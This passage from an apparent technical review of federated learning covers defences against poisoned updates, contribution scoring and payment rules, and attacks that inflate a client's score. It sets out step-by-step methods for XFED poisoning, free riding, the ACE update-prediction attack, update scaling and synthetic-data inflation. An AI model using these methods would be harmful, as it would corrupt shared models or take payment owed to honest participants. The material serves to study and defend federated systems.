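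When few clients are compromised, random selection protects the model. In one simulation, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so it would pick at least one of three or four compromised clients in only about one round in 200. With clipping, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most tests, even when 1% of clients were compromised. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. These tests covered only untargeted attacks. Dao and colleagues found that clipping does much worse against patient backdoor attackers who control 10% of clients.

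Chen and colleagues also think that many tests exaggerate the danger. Some attacks need at least four malicious clients among the ten selected in a round. For a 99% chance of this, an attacker would need to control 71 of the federation's 100 clients. They also argue that attacking for five rounds in a row is almost impossible, but their figure of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, is the chance that one particular client is selected in all five. An attacker with 20 of the 100 clients would have at least one selected in about 90% of rounds, and would have at least one selected in every one of five consecutive rounds about 60% of the time.

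Developers seem to share this relaxed view, or at least to have other priorities. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed offered a robust aggregation rule.

Mouri and colleagues disagree. They accept that coordinating 200,000 hacked phones would be difficult, but argue that the phones don't need to communicate. Malware could infect them all and leave each to attack alone. Their attack, XFED, uses only what one client can see:

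1. The client trains honestly and gets the result φ that it would normally send.
2. It looks at how much each parameter of the shared model has changed from round to round. For each parameter, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, and combines these numbers into one length, μ.
3. It sends φ − μφ/‖φ‖, which moves the honest result a distance μ in the opposite direction.

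The attacker can tell roughly how large an update the server will accept from past changes in the shared model. The infected clients can also act alike without exchanging messages, because they all run the same program.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 20% of clients used this attack. The data was IID.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81 | 77 |
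| FLAME | 79 | 68 |
| FoolsGold | 36 | 54 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 51 |
| Median | 12 | 26 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 22 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 9 |

FLAME, one of the better defences in the 2025 benchmark, barely helped, and on MNIST XFED defeated it even when only 5% of clients were malicious. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where the server can collect clean data, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. They also object that FLTrust breaks the federated learning principle that the server should not store client data, but this objection is weak because the clean examples don't have to come from clients.

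XFED is a serious attack, but it doesn't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim, which concerns much smaller shares of attackers. Even Mouri and colleagues' test with 50,000 clients assumed that 20%, or 10,000 devices, were malicious. Attacking without coordination makes a large group of infected phones easier to run, but somebody still has to infect them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether malware could reach several per cent of an app's users undetected, and neither tested that.

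### A federation of ten organisations

The argument from scale fails for a federation of ten organisations. All ten take part in every round, so random selection cannot keep an attacker out. One dishonest member is 10% of the clients, at least 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a federation of 50 organisations, but the organisations themselves followed the protocol. The attackers were people who gave them false data, such as dishonest customers of a bank. These attackers did no noticeable harm, even when they were concentrated in a few organisations.

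For the organisations themselves, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on the argument about contracts, but say a plausible attack would involve a strong incentive, such as money. Payment by contribution provides that incentive, and a contract is a weak deterrent if the other members can't prove that an odd update was deliberate.

Tests in which 10% or 20% of clients are attackers are implausible for a billion phones but fairly realistic for a small consortium, where one attacker among ten or five members makes up that share. The usual set-up is less suitable for measuring recall, the share of attackers that a defence catches. With only one attacker, the defence either catches it or misses it in each run, so researchers would need to repeat the test many times, varying which member is the attacker, to get a reliable estimate.

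### Payments are missing from the results

The usual measures, such as accuracy and backdoor success, don't track how much each participant is paid. If one of five banks doubles its contribution score without changing the model, the other four lose money, but these measures stay the same. They also don't show what an honest company loses when a defence gives its update no weight.

In one attack in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, called Mimic, malicious clients copy an honest client's update. Mimic was the least harmful of the eight untargeted attacks on MNIST, where average accuracy was 94%, compared with 95% without an attack. But in a federation that pays for updates, a company that copied a rival could collect money for data it doesn't have. To measure that, researchers would have to record every client's score and payment with and without the attack.

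## How contribution scores are computed and turned into payments

Researchers have proposed many ways to score clients and convert the scores into rewards. The choice of method can change who earns most even when every client is honest.

The simplest scores rely on what clients report about themselves, such as how many training examples they hold, how good their data is or how fast their connection is. *ACE*, by Xu and colleagues, points out in its review of scoring methods that clients can lie about all of these. The other methods calculate scores from the updates clients send.

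### Scoring each client separately

One approach is to measure how closely a client's update agrees with everyone's combined update. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, do this in a system called RFFL. The server rescales the updates to the same length and averages them, weighted by each client's current reputation, to get a combined update g. It then calculates

new reputation = 0.95 × old reputation + 0.05 × cos(gᵢ, g)

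where gᵢ is the client's update and cos is cosine similarity. Unlike FLTrust, RFFL needs no clean data, so the clients themselves determine the standard by which the server judges them.

Scoring clients by the cosine similarity between their update and the combined update favours those that resemble the majority. Suppose that two clients send the update (1, 0) and a third sends (0, 1). With equal weights, the combined update points in the direction (2, 1). The first two clients score 0.89 each and the third scores 0.45, although it is the only one whose update the server couldn't have got from another client.

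If the server has a validation set, it can test each client's model directly. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, call their version CFFL. The server divides each client's validation accuracy by the sum of all the clients' accuracies to get x, and calculates this round's score as

sinh(5x)

The function sinh rises faster than a straight line, so it exaggerates differences. If four clients reach 80% accuracy and a fifth reaches 40%, the fifth gets 43% of the others' score instead of half. The server averages this score with the client's previous reputation.

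Scoring a client by testing its model alone works badly when clients' data complement one another. A hospital that sees only a rare disease would train a poor general model by itself, but adding its data to everyone else's could help a great deal.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Other scores measure what a client adds to a group. Let v(S) be the value of a model trained by the group S, for example its gain in accuracy over an untrained model, in percentage points. Suppose that clients A and B have similar data, while C has a small dataset that covers different cases:

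| Group | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 40 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The leave-one-out score is the loss in value when one client leaves the full group N:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

A scores 70 − 60 = 10, B also scores 10, and C scores 70 − 50 = 20. A and B score low because each can largely replace the other. If their data were identical, both would score zero, even though losing both would ruin the model.

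Another option is to pay each client for what it adds when it joins. If the clients join in the order A, B, C, then A adds 40, B adds 10 and C adds 20. But A earns four times as much as B only because it came first. The Shapley value removes this effect by averaging over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 10 | 20 |
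| B, A, C | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 26.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

With n clients, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S that don't include i

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before client i.

*Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) also describes the least core. Ideally, every group would get at least what it could achieve alone, but this is often impossible, so the least core uses the scores that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the example, these scores are 25, 25 and 20. B and C together get 45, which is 15 less than the 60 they could achieve without A, and no other division has a smaller maximum shortfall.

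If the three clients share a profit of €7 million in proportion to their scores, the payments are:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of own model | €3.11m | €3.11m | €0.78m |
| Leave-one-out | €1.75m | €1.75m | €3.50m |
| Shapley value | €2.67m | €2.67m | €1.67m |
| Least core | €2.50m | €2.50m | €2.00m |

C earns twice as much as A under leave-one-out but less than A under every other rule. C's payment varies by a factor of 4.5 across the rules, although no client's data or behaviour has changed.

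The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the full group. They do here (70), whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to only 40.
- **Symmetry:** two clients that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- **Null player:** a client that adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if the value is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two test sets, a client's score is the sum of its scores on each.

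Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies all four axioms, a result that *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) restates for federated learning. But the axioms only concern how to divide the values the server has measured, and none of them requires that clients earn the most by behaving honestly.

### Making the Shapley value affordable

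Leave-one-out requires n + 1 models for n clients, while the exact Shapley value requires one for every possible group of clients. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives a figure of 10!, or 3,628,800, rounds of retraining for ten clients. That figure counts the orders in which clients can join, but many orders share the same groups, so a server that stores its results needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. Each extra client doubles that number, so 20 clients would need about a million. The clients also have to agree on a test set.

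*A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) avoids the retraining with a method called FedSV. In each round, the server combines different subsets of the updates it has already received and tests the resulting models. It uses the results to calculate Shapley values for the round, then adds these up over all rounds. Clients don't have to train or send anything extra.

FedSV differs from the original Shapley value. Every client starts each round from a model that all the clients helped to train, so FedSV can't measure what a smaller group would have achieved alone. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) warns that FedSV may also be unfair. For instance, if the server picks only some clients in each round, two clients with identical data can get different totals because the server picked them at different times.

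FedSV replaces training with testing, but ten clients and 100 rounds still require about 100,000 tests. The server can reduce this number by sampling only some of the orders in which clients could be added. According to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026), sampling cuts the number of tests for n clients from the order of 2ⁿ to n log² n. Ignoring constant factors, 20 clients would then require a few hundred tests instead of about a million.

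The server's choice of orders to sample affects the scores, because clients usually add more when they join early. If it sampled only the first two orders in the table above, A would score 40 and B 10. Sampling A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B puts each client in each position once. A then scores 33.3, B 20 and C 16.7, which is better but still gives two equivalent clients different scores. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that some groups affect the final scores much more than others, so a server can also save work by concentrating on those groups.

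GTG-Shapley, a widely used method, combines several shortcuts. According to Pejo and colleagues, the server skips rounds in which the model barely improves, samples orders for adding clients so that each client appears near the front equally often, and stops working through an order once further clients add almost nothing.

Sampling can be fairly accurate. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) compared several approximations for eight data providers, each with 100 records of used-car prices. Averaging over random orders gave a typical error of 2.2% and an average of 0.8 inversions in the ranking. Kernel estimation, another common method, gave an error of 11% and 5.2 inversions. Even an error of 2% can reverse the order of two similar clients.

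An option that takes less computation is to change what the score measures. *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines the value of a group of clients as the cosine between the group's combined update and the combined update of all clients. It approximates each client's Shapley value by the cosine for that client's update alone, which is essentially the RFFL score. In the paper's experiments, the resulting system, GDR, added at most 0.4 times the training time, compared with up to 2 times for CFFL and up to 141 times for a Shapley method that used validation accuracy.

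The approximation works well in the earlier example with updates (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The exact Shapley values give the clients 39.9%, 39.9% and 20.2% of the total, and the simple cosines give 40%, 40% and 20%. The third client therefore scores low because value is measured by agreement, and calculating the Shapley value exactly barely changes the score.

### Which scores identify the most useful clients?

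Nobody knows the true contributions in a real federation, so researchers have to test scores indirectly. In the 2024 comparison, Chen and colleagues removed clients one at a time, starting with the highest scorer, and retrained the model. The faster accuracy fell, the better they judged the score. They trained small neural networks with eight simulated clients on five tabular datasets, including census records and bank marketing data.

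The exact Shapley value did best overall. When clients differed only in how much data they had, scoring each client's own model worked almost as well, while leave-one-out was barely better than removing clients at random because losing any one client made little difference when they all had similar data. Leave-one-out did better when clients had different mixes of classes. Sampled versions of the Shapley value were less effective than the exact one, and GTG-Shapley and a similar round-by-round method had limited ability to identify the most useful clients.

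This test is only a rough guide to fair payment, because its result can depend on how many clients the researchers remove. In the three-client example, leave-one-out removes C first and leaves a gain of 50, while the Shapley value removes A or B first and leaves 60, so leave-one-out looks better. After a second removal, the Shapley value looks better, because it leaves only C, with a gain of 10, while leave-one-out leaves A or B, with a gain of 40.

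In the same comparison, calculating exact Shapley values took 13 to 39 minutes when value was measured by test accuracy, but only 7 to 21 seconds when it was measured by cosine similarity to the combined update. Cosine similarity was a good substitute for test accuracy as long as the clients were honest. It became much less reliable when two of the eight clients flipped most of their labels, because the combined update was then wrong.

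Newer methods are designed to compute accurate scores from a single training run. *Ripple Shapley*, which Zeng, Tian and colleagues presented in 2026, scores individual training examples by their "drop" and "ripple". The drop is an example's immediate effect on validation loss, scaled by the client's weight in the average, and the ripple is its effect on later versions of the model.

To estimate the ripple, the server tracks how a small change to the model would carry over from one round to the next. In a model with one parameter, each round multiplies the change by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.1 and h = 2, 80% of the change remains after one round and about 1% after 20. For a large model, h is a very large matrix, so Zeng and colleagues keep only the directions in which the loss curves most. In their experiments, most ripples hardly changed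 after 20 rounds.

The table shows the average time for 100 rounds on handwritten digits and small photos. S-FedAvg and AFedSV+ are two other methods that use approximate Shapley values.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Training without scores | 481 seconds |
| Ripple Shapley | 985 seconds |
| S-FedAvg | 4,532 seconds |
| FedSV | 48,283 seconds |
| AFedSV+ | 61,438 seconds |

Ripple Shapley is clearly fast, but the evidence for its accuracy is weaker. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare its scores with exact Shapley values, arguing that numerical agreement is weak evidence of practical usefulness. Instead, they used the scores to weight clients during training and showed that the model performed well despite noisy and unbalanced data. But scores that are good enough to reduce the influence of noisy clients can still divide money unfairly between two good ones.

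Two features of Ripple Shapley could also cause disputes over payment. Clients calculate the drops themselves and upload them, so the server again has to trust their reports. And if two clients have identical data but one joins only in the final rounds, they get different scores. Zeng and colleagues defend this by comparing it to the advantage of entering a market early. That is reasonable if the federation wants to reward early help, but a company that joined late for legal reasons may not see it as fair.

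### How much scores vary by chance

Scores also vary between runs. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) identifies two sources of randomness: the sampling used to approximate the score, and the training itself.

Pejo and colleagues measured this variation in a federation of five clients with IID photos. They assigned random labels to a share of each client's photos, rising from none for the first client to all for the fifth, and trained the model ten times. The table compares GTG-Shapley with ADP, a cosine score. ADP averages the distance 1 − cos over the rounds so far and calls the result θ. The score is tanh(1/(2θ)), so closer agreement gives a higher score.

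| Share of random labels | GTG-Shapley | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.3% ± 3.1 | 21.5% ± 0.1 |
| 25% | 19.3% ± 4.9 | 21.3% ± 0.0 |
| 50% | 19.7% ± 5.7 | 20.6% ± 0.0 |
| 75% | 21.8% ± 3.0 | 19.3% ± 0.0 |
| 100% | 18.9% ± 2.5 | 17.3% ± 0.1 |

If the clients shared €10 million by GTG-Shapley score, the client with perfect labels would get €2.03 million on average, and the one with purely random labels would get €1.89 million. The first client's payment would typically vary by about €310,000 between runs, more than twice the difference between those two averages. The client with 75% random labels would earn the most.

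ADP is far more stable and ranks the clients correctly, but it still gives the client with useless labels 17.3% of the money, not far below an equal share.

The aggregation rule also affects scores. When the server used Krum instead of FedAvg in the same test, ADP gave its two highest scores to the two clients with the worst labels. In another test, one client held 51% of the data. ADP gave it 56% of the total score, probably because FedAvg gives large clients more weight, which pulls the combined update towards theirs. GTG-Shapley gave the same client 18.7% under FedAvg and 21.5% under FedProx, a variant that keeps clients' models closer to the shared one. If €10 million were divided by score, switching from FedAvg to FedProx would raise that client's payment by €280,000, although the scores also varied by about that much from run to run.

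A federation could reduce random variation by training several times and averaging the scores, but this multiplies the computation needed. It could also agree in advance to treat small differences in score as ties.

### Turning scores into money

The simplest payment rule adds up each client's scores over all rounds and divides by the total for everyone:

payment to i = budget × (total score of i) / (sum of all clients' total scores)

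This works well if all scores are positive. But Shapley and leave-one-out scores are negative when a client makes the model worse, and the cosine is negative when an update points away from the combined one. Xu, Lyu and colleagues note that random variation in training can give even an honest client a negative score. In the *ACE* experiments, Xu and colleagues calculated shares with the formula above, and some were negative.

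Suppose three clients score 30, 20 and −10. There are several ways to divide the budget:

| Rule | First client | Second client | Third client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total | 75% | 50% | −25% |
| Set negative scores to zero | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Raise all scores by 10 | 57% | 43% | 0% |

Under the first rule, the third client has to pay the others, which few companies would agree to when a low score may be due to bad luck. The second rule avoids this but treats a harmless client and a very harmful one alike. Pejo and colleagues use the third approach, a minimum offset, before normalising. This makes the payments to good clients depend on how bad the worst client is. For example, if the third client had scored −100, the first two would have received 52% and 48%.

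Dividing by the total can also mean that only the most harmful client gets paid. If the third client scores −60, the total is −10, and the formula gives the clients −300%, −200% and 600%. A federation therefore needs to decide how to handle negative scores before training starts.

### Rewards other than money

A server can also use scores to remove clients. RFFL permanently removes any client whose reputation falls below 1/(3N), where N is the number of clients. With ten clients, the average reputation is 0.1 and the limit is 0.033. CFFL uses the same limit when clients have different amounts of data, but halves it when they have different numbers of classes, because honest clients' scores then vary more. To choose between these limits, a server would have to know in advance how its clients' data differs.

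The third kind of reward is a better copy of the model. In GDR, the server sends each client only the largest entries of the combined update and sets the rest to zero. The number of entries that client i receives is

D × tanh(βrᵢ) / maxⱼ tanh(βrⱼ)

where D is the number of parameters and rᵢ is the client's reputation. The client with the highest reputation gets the whole update. A larger β gives the other clients more, and as β grows without limit, everyone gets the same model.

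Xu, Lyu and colleagues tested this with five clients that each had 600 handwritten digits. Three of the clients had some random labels.

| Share of random labels | Average score | Share of each update received |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (two clients) | 0.33 and 0.34 | 97% and 99% |
| 20% | 0.19 | 65% |
| 40% | 0.09 | 32% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 17% |

Unlike money, a model can be copied, so giving one client a better version doesn't leave less for the others. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) uses this to set the value of each client's model to

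rewardᵢ = k × φᵢ^ρ

where φᵢ is the client's Shapley value, and k is chosen so that the top client gets the best model available. Take two clients with Shapley values of 5 and 3, and a joint model worth 8. With ρ = 1, the first client gets the full model and the second gets one worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8. But if the second client could train a model worth 5 alone, it would do better to leave. Lowering ρ to 0.5 raises its reward to 6.2, which makes it worth staying but weakens the link between contribution and reward.

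*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) proposes measuring proportional rather than absolute improvements. Raising a model's value from 10 to 20 would then count for more than raising it from 60 to 75, although the second adds more points.

The experiments on RFFL, CFFL and GDR all measure fairness by the correlation between the accuracy each client achieves alone and the accuracy of the model it receives. GDR scored above 0.8 in every test, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This measure assumes that a client's solo accuracy is its true contribution. In the three-client example, a system that gave C the best model in return for its valuable, unusual data would appear unfair.

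## Attacks that raise a client's score while the model stays accurate

A client that wants more than its data is worth can skip training and send the server a fake update. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first paper to study this behaviour, which it calls free riding. A client might do it because it has no suitable data, doesn't want to expose its data, or wants to save computation. The free rider gets the model without helping to train it, and may also get money if the federation pays by contribution.

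### Free riding

A client that sends random numbers as a fake update would get a score of about zero from a server that uses cosine similarity, because a random direction in a model with millions of parameters is almost at right angles to any other.

A free rider can send a more convincing fake update by resubmitting the combined update from the previous round, which it gets by subtracting the previous shared model from the current one (wₜ − wₜ₋₁). Lin and colleagues call this the delta weights attack. The fake resembles an honest update because it averages what everyone sent one round earlier, and Lin and colleagues expect it to pass most checks for a drop in accuracy on a validation set. Two free riders who both did this would send identical updates, which would expose them, so a more careful free rider adds a little random noise.

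Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, studied an even lazier client, which returns the shared model unchanged. Its update is zero. If free riders claim to hold a share s of all the data, FedAvg gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1 − s) × (average update of the honest clients)

The free riders slow training down but don't change its direction. If they claim half the data, each round moves the model half as far, and if they claim 90%, it moves a tenth as far. Fraboni and colleagues prove that training still leads, on average, to the model the honest clients would have produced alone, assuming each client's loss is roughly bowl-shaped. The final model also varies more from run to run as the free riders' claimed share grows.

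A server can spot an update of exactly zero, so Fraboni and colleagues also analysed free riders who add noise to the returned model. The result still holds, with somewhat more variation. In their experiments, five honest clients trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works alongside one, five or 45 free riders. The final accuracy always stayed within the normal range for honest training, even with 45 free riders, when the loss was still far from its minimum at the end of training.

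The baseline for this result is a model trained by the honest clients alone. If a client with useful data stops training, the federation also loses that data, and accuracy may well fall.

### Catching free riders

Lin and colleagues built a detector that learns what typical updates look like and also checks how widely the numbers in each update are spread. With one free rider among 100 clients, it detected every kind of fake update they tried. With 20 free riders who added noise, no threshold separated them cleanly from the honest clients. All these tests used handwritten digits and a small network.

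Free riding is harder when the server picks only some clients in each round. A client that takes part in every tenth round sees shared models that are ten rounds apart, so the difference between them is much larger than an ordinary update. In a test where the server selected clients this way, the detector caught all 20 free riders. A consortium of ten companies doesn't get this protection, because every company takes part in every round.

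A company might also train honestly for a while and then stop, perhaps because its budget changes. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that an earlier detector often missed such clients because it added up evidence over all rounds, so the honest rounds hid the later free-riding. The new method judges each round separately. Each client uploads a record of how often each parameter in one layer changed by more than average during local training. A free rider has to invent this record. The server uses past shared models to calculate the records a client would produce by copying them, then looks for clients with similar records. It also compares the clients' records with one another.

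The main tests used ten clients, one of which stopped training after two honest rounds. Across 40 combinations of dataset, data split and attack, the detector's F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 and 0.86 in the other. The low score came mostly from a single run, in which an honest client's record happened to look like a copy. This is a strong result against free riders who reuse old models, but the detector depends on records that clients supply themselves, and the server's simulation becomes less useful as a free rider adds more noise.

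Researchers who propose contribution scores tend to test them against much weaker free riders. Xu and Lyu tested RFFL, the reputation system based on cosine similarity, against clients that sent random numbers. According to Nakamura, earlier work had found RFFL ineffective against delta weights. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tested its score against a client that duplicated a very small amount of data until its dataset was of average size, but did nothing else to deceive the server.

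### ACE: predicting the next update

A client that resubmits the last combined update is always one round out of date. In ACE, Xu and colleagues' attack, the client instead predicts the next combined update.

The attacker controls one or more clients and sees the shared models the server broadcasts. It can't see the other clients' updates, the server's validation data or its own scores. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the server's scoring method, since a federation would normally tell its members.

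A client can't calculate which update would earn the highest score. It aims instead for one close to the combined update, because that update draws on everyone's data, including data from the clients the server values most. To predict the next combined gradient, it takes the last one and adjusts it for how far the parameters have moved since, which is how FLDetector's server predicts each client's gradient.

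Take a model with two parameters. In the last two rounds, the combined gradients were (1, 3) and (0.8, 1.2). The server subtracted them in turn, which moved the parameters from (5, 5) to (4, 2) and then to (3.2, 0.8). When the first parameter moved by −1, its gradient changed by −0.2, a rate of 0.2. When the second moved by −3, its gradient changed by −1.8, a rate of 0.6. The parameters have since moved by (−0.8, −1.2), so the client predicts

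- first parameter: 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.64
- second parameter: 1.2 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = 0.48

If the loss is quadratic, the client's estimate of the new gradient is exact, even though the client has used no data. Resubmitting the old gradient, (0.8, 1.2), would give a cosine similarity of only 0.94 to the new one. For a real network, the client uses a standard approximation that needs only the last few shared models.

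The approximation sometimes fails badly. When it predicts an unusually large change, the client resubmits the previous update or trains honestly instead. This precaution made no difference under RFFL, but it was essential in one test of CFFL, which scores each client's model by its validation accuracy. In that test, the clients had different amounts of data, and the attacker got 5.3% of the total score and stayed in last place without the precaution, but got 10.6% and climbed eight places with it.

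Predicting is also much faster than training. For a small image-recognition network, predicting took 0.004 seconds per round, while honest training took 1.10 seconds.

### How much the scores rose

Xu and colleagues tested ACE against five scoring methods: FedSV, leave-one-out, CFFL, GDR and RFFL. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes. Ten clients trained for 60 rounds, and the attacker was usually the client that scored lowest when everyone was honest.

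The table shows the results for RFFL on CIFAR-10. Scores are shares of the total, so an equal share would be 0.100. In the second row, the client with the most data had about ten times as much as the client with the least.

| Clients' data | Attacker's score, honest | Attacker's score, ACE | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal random shares | 0.096 | 0.192 | 71.78% | 70.72% |
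| Different amounts | 0.045 | 0.196 | 71.03% | 70.90% |
| Different numbers of classes | 0.093 | 0.189 | 57.66% | 57.36% |

Suppose the ten clients divide $100,000 in proportion to these scores. In the second row, the attacker's payment rises from $4,500 to $19,600. The other nine share $80,400 instead of $95,500, so each loses about $1,700 on average. The model gets about 13 more photos wrong out of every 10,000, too small a change to notice.

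ACE also raised the attacker's score under the other four methods. When the data was non-IID, it raised the score more than three alternatives did: resubmitting the last update, enlarging an honest update, and padding the client's dataset with altered copies of its own images. But a large rise in rank can bring only a small rise in payment. Under CFFL on Tiny-ImageNet, when clients held different numbers of classes, the attacker rose from last place to second. Its score was then 0.108, only slightly more than an equal share, because CFFL gave all the clients similar scores.

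The attacker doesn't need to know the scoring method either. Xu and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of the method the attacker expected and the method the server used, and the attacker rose eight or nine places in each.

The ACE paper's claim that the attack keeps accuracy within 1% of the best result is slightly too strong. When clients held equal shares of CIFAR-10 and CFFL scored their contributions, accuracy fell from 71.84% with honest training to 70.44% with the attack. That was the largest fall in any of the 45 combinations of dataset, data split and scoring method. In 27 of them, accuracy was higher with the attack than without it, by up to 3.75 percentage points.

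An attacker whose own data is poor may improve the model's accuracy by replacing its weak update with an estimate of the update that the other clients' data would produce. But the estimate contains no information that those clients haven't already supplied, so the attacker is being paid for their data.

Choosing the lowest-scoring client as the attacker makes the results look more dramatic, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring client has much less room to raise its score. The choice is still reasonable, because a client with poor data has the most to gain from cheating.

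### An average that includes the client's own update

RFFL and GDR compare each client's update with a combined update that already contains it. A client can therefore raise its score by making the combined update more like its own.

Suppose one client sends (1, 0) and another sends (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it. If the first client triples its update to (3, 0), the average becomes (1.5, 0.5). The first client's similarity rises to 0.95 and the second's falls to 0.32. The first client now gets three-quarters of the money instead of half, although its update points in the same direction as before and the second client has not changed its update.

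Xu and colleagues prove that when the server scores clients by their cosine similarity to a weighted average, enlarging an update never lowers its sender's score. They also prove that an attacker who enlarges its update enough can overtake any other client whose update points in a different direction. On CIFAR-10, with clients holding different amounts of data, multiplying the predicted update by 2.5 raised the attacker's score from 0.196 to 0.212, so most of the gain came from the prediction rather than the scaling.

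Clipping stops the scaling attack. If the maximum length is 1, the server shortens (3, 0) to (1, 0), and both similarities return to 0.71. Clipping doesn't stop the prediction attack, because a predicted update is about as long as an honest one.

RFFL as Xu and Lyu designed it should also be immune to scaling, because the server rescales all updates to the same length before averaging them. The small gain that Xu and colleagues measured suggests they tested a version without this step. But RFFL still weights each update by its sender's reputation, which has a similar effect to scaling. In the example, if both updates have length 1 and the first client holds three-quarters of the total reputation, the similarities are again 0.95 and 0.32. This is a ratio of three to one, so the first client keeps its advantage in every later round.

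The server could instead compare each client with the average of the others. In the example, both clients would then score 0 however long their updates were. This removes the feedback, but it penalises a client with unusual data even more, because the client's own update would no longer count towards the average it is compared with. ACE would also still largely work, since a good prediction of the combined update resembles the other clients' average too.

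### Testing ACE against existing defences

Xu and colleagues list six countermeasures to ACE: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FABA, Sniper and random guessing. FABA flags the update furthest from the average. Sniper finds the largest group of updates that all lie close to one another and flags the rest.

Each defence served as a detector that had to identify the malicious client among the ten in every round. The server was told how many attackers there were, which should have made the task easier. The table gives each defence's precision on CIFAR-10 when clients had different amounts of data.

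| Defence | Precision, CFFL | Precision, RFFL |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| FABA | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Sniper | 0.022 | 0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A precision of 0.017 means that Multi-Krum caught the attacker in one round out of 60 and flagged an honest client in the other 59. Random guessing would catch the attacker in about six rounds. The results were almost the same for the other two ways of dividing the data, and enlarging the predicted update by up to 2.5 times didn't make the attacker easier to find. The defences did worse than chance because most of them flag updates far from the average, and a predicted update lies close to it.

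FoolsGold, which looks for updates that are too similar, is weak against a lone attacker and did not catch this one in any test.

The experiment measured whether a defence flagged the attacker, but not how the payments would have changed if the server had acted on the results. It also left out defences that use clean data, such as FLTrust and Zeno. Xu and colleagues argue that these would fail because ACE already inflates scores based on validation data, but they didn't test this. The argument is plausible, especially for FLTrust, which accepts any update that points in roughly the right direction. Nakamura didn't test the newer free-rider detector against ACE either. A predicted update isn't an exact copy of an old one, so it is unclear how well the server's simulation would match it.

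### Synthetic data for missing classes

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that does train, but partly on images it has made up.

The attack works because FedSV and leave-one-out can reward a client for covering classes that few other clients hold. The attacker has a generator, a neural network trained in advance to produce images similar to those in the task. The attacker uses it to make a small batch of images for classes that are rare or missing in its own data.

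In each round, the attacker adjusts these images to meet three conditions:

- The gradient they produce should point in the same direction as a reference for honest training.
- That gradient should be about as long as the reference.
- The current model should classify the images as the intended classes.

The first two conditions make the update look normal, and the third keeps the images useful for training. The attacker then trains on its real and synthetic images together and uploads the result.

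The tests used ten clients, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. As in the ACE experiments, the attacker was the client that ranked last when every client was honest. The table shows the results under FedSV for three image-recognition networks. SVHN is a set of photos of house numbers.

| Data and network | Rank with attack | Share of total score | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy with attack |
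|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 | 16.8% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 6 | 7.6% | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4 | 11.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 6 | 7.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, WRN-28-10 | 7 | 8.9% | 64.5% | 60.1% |
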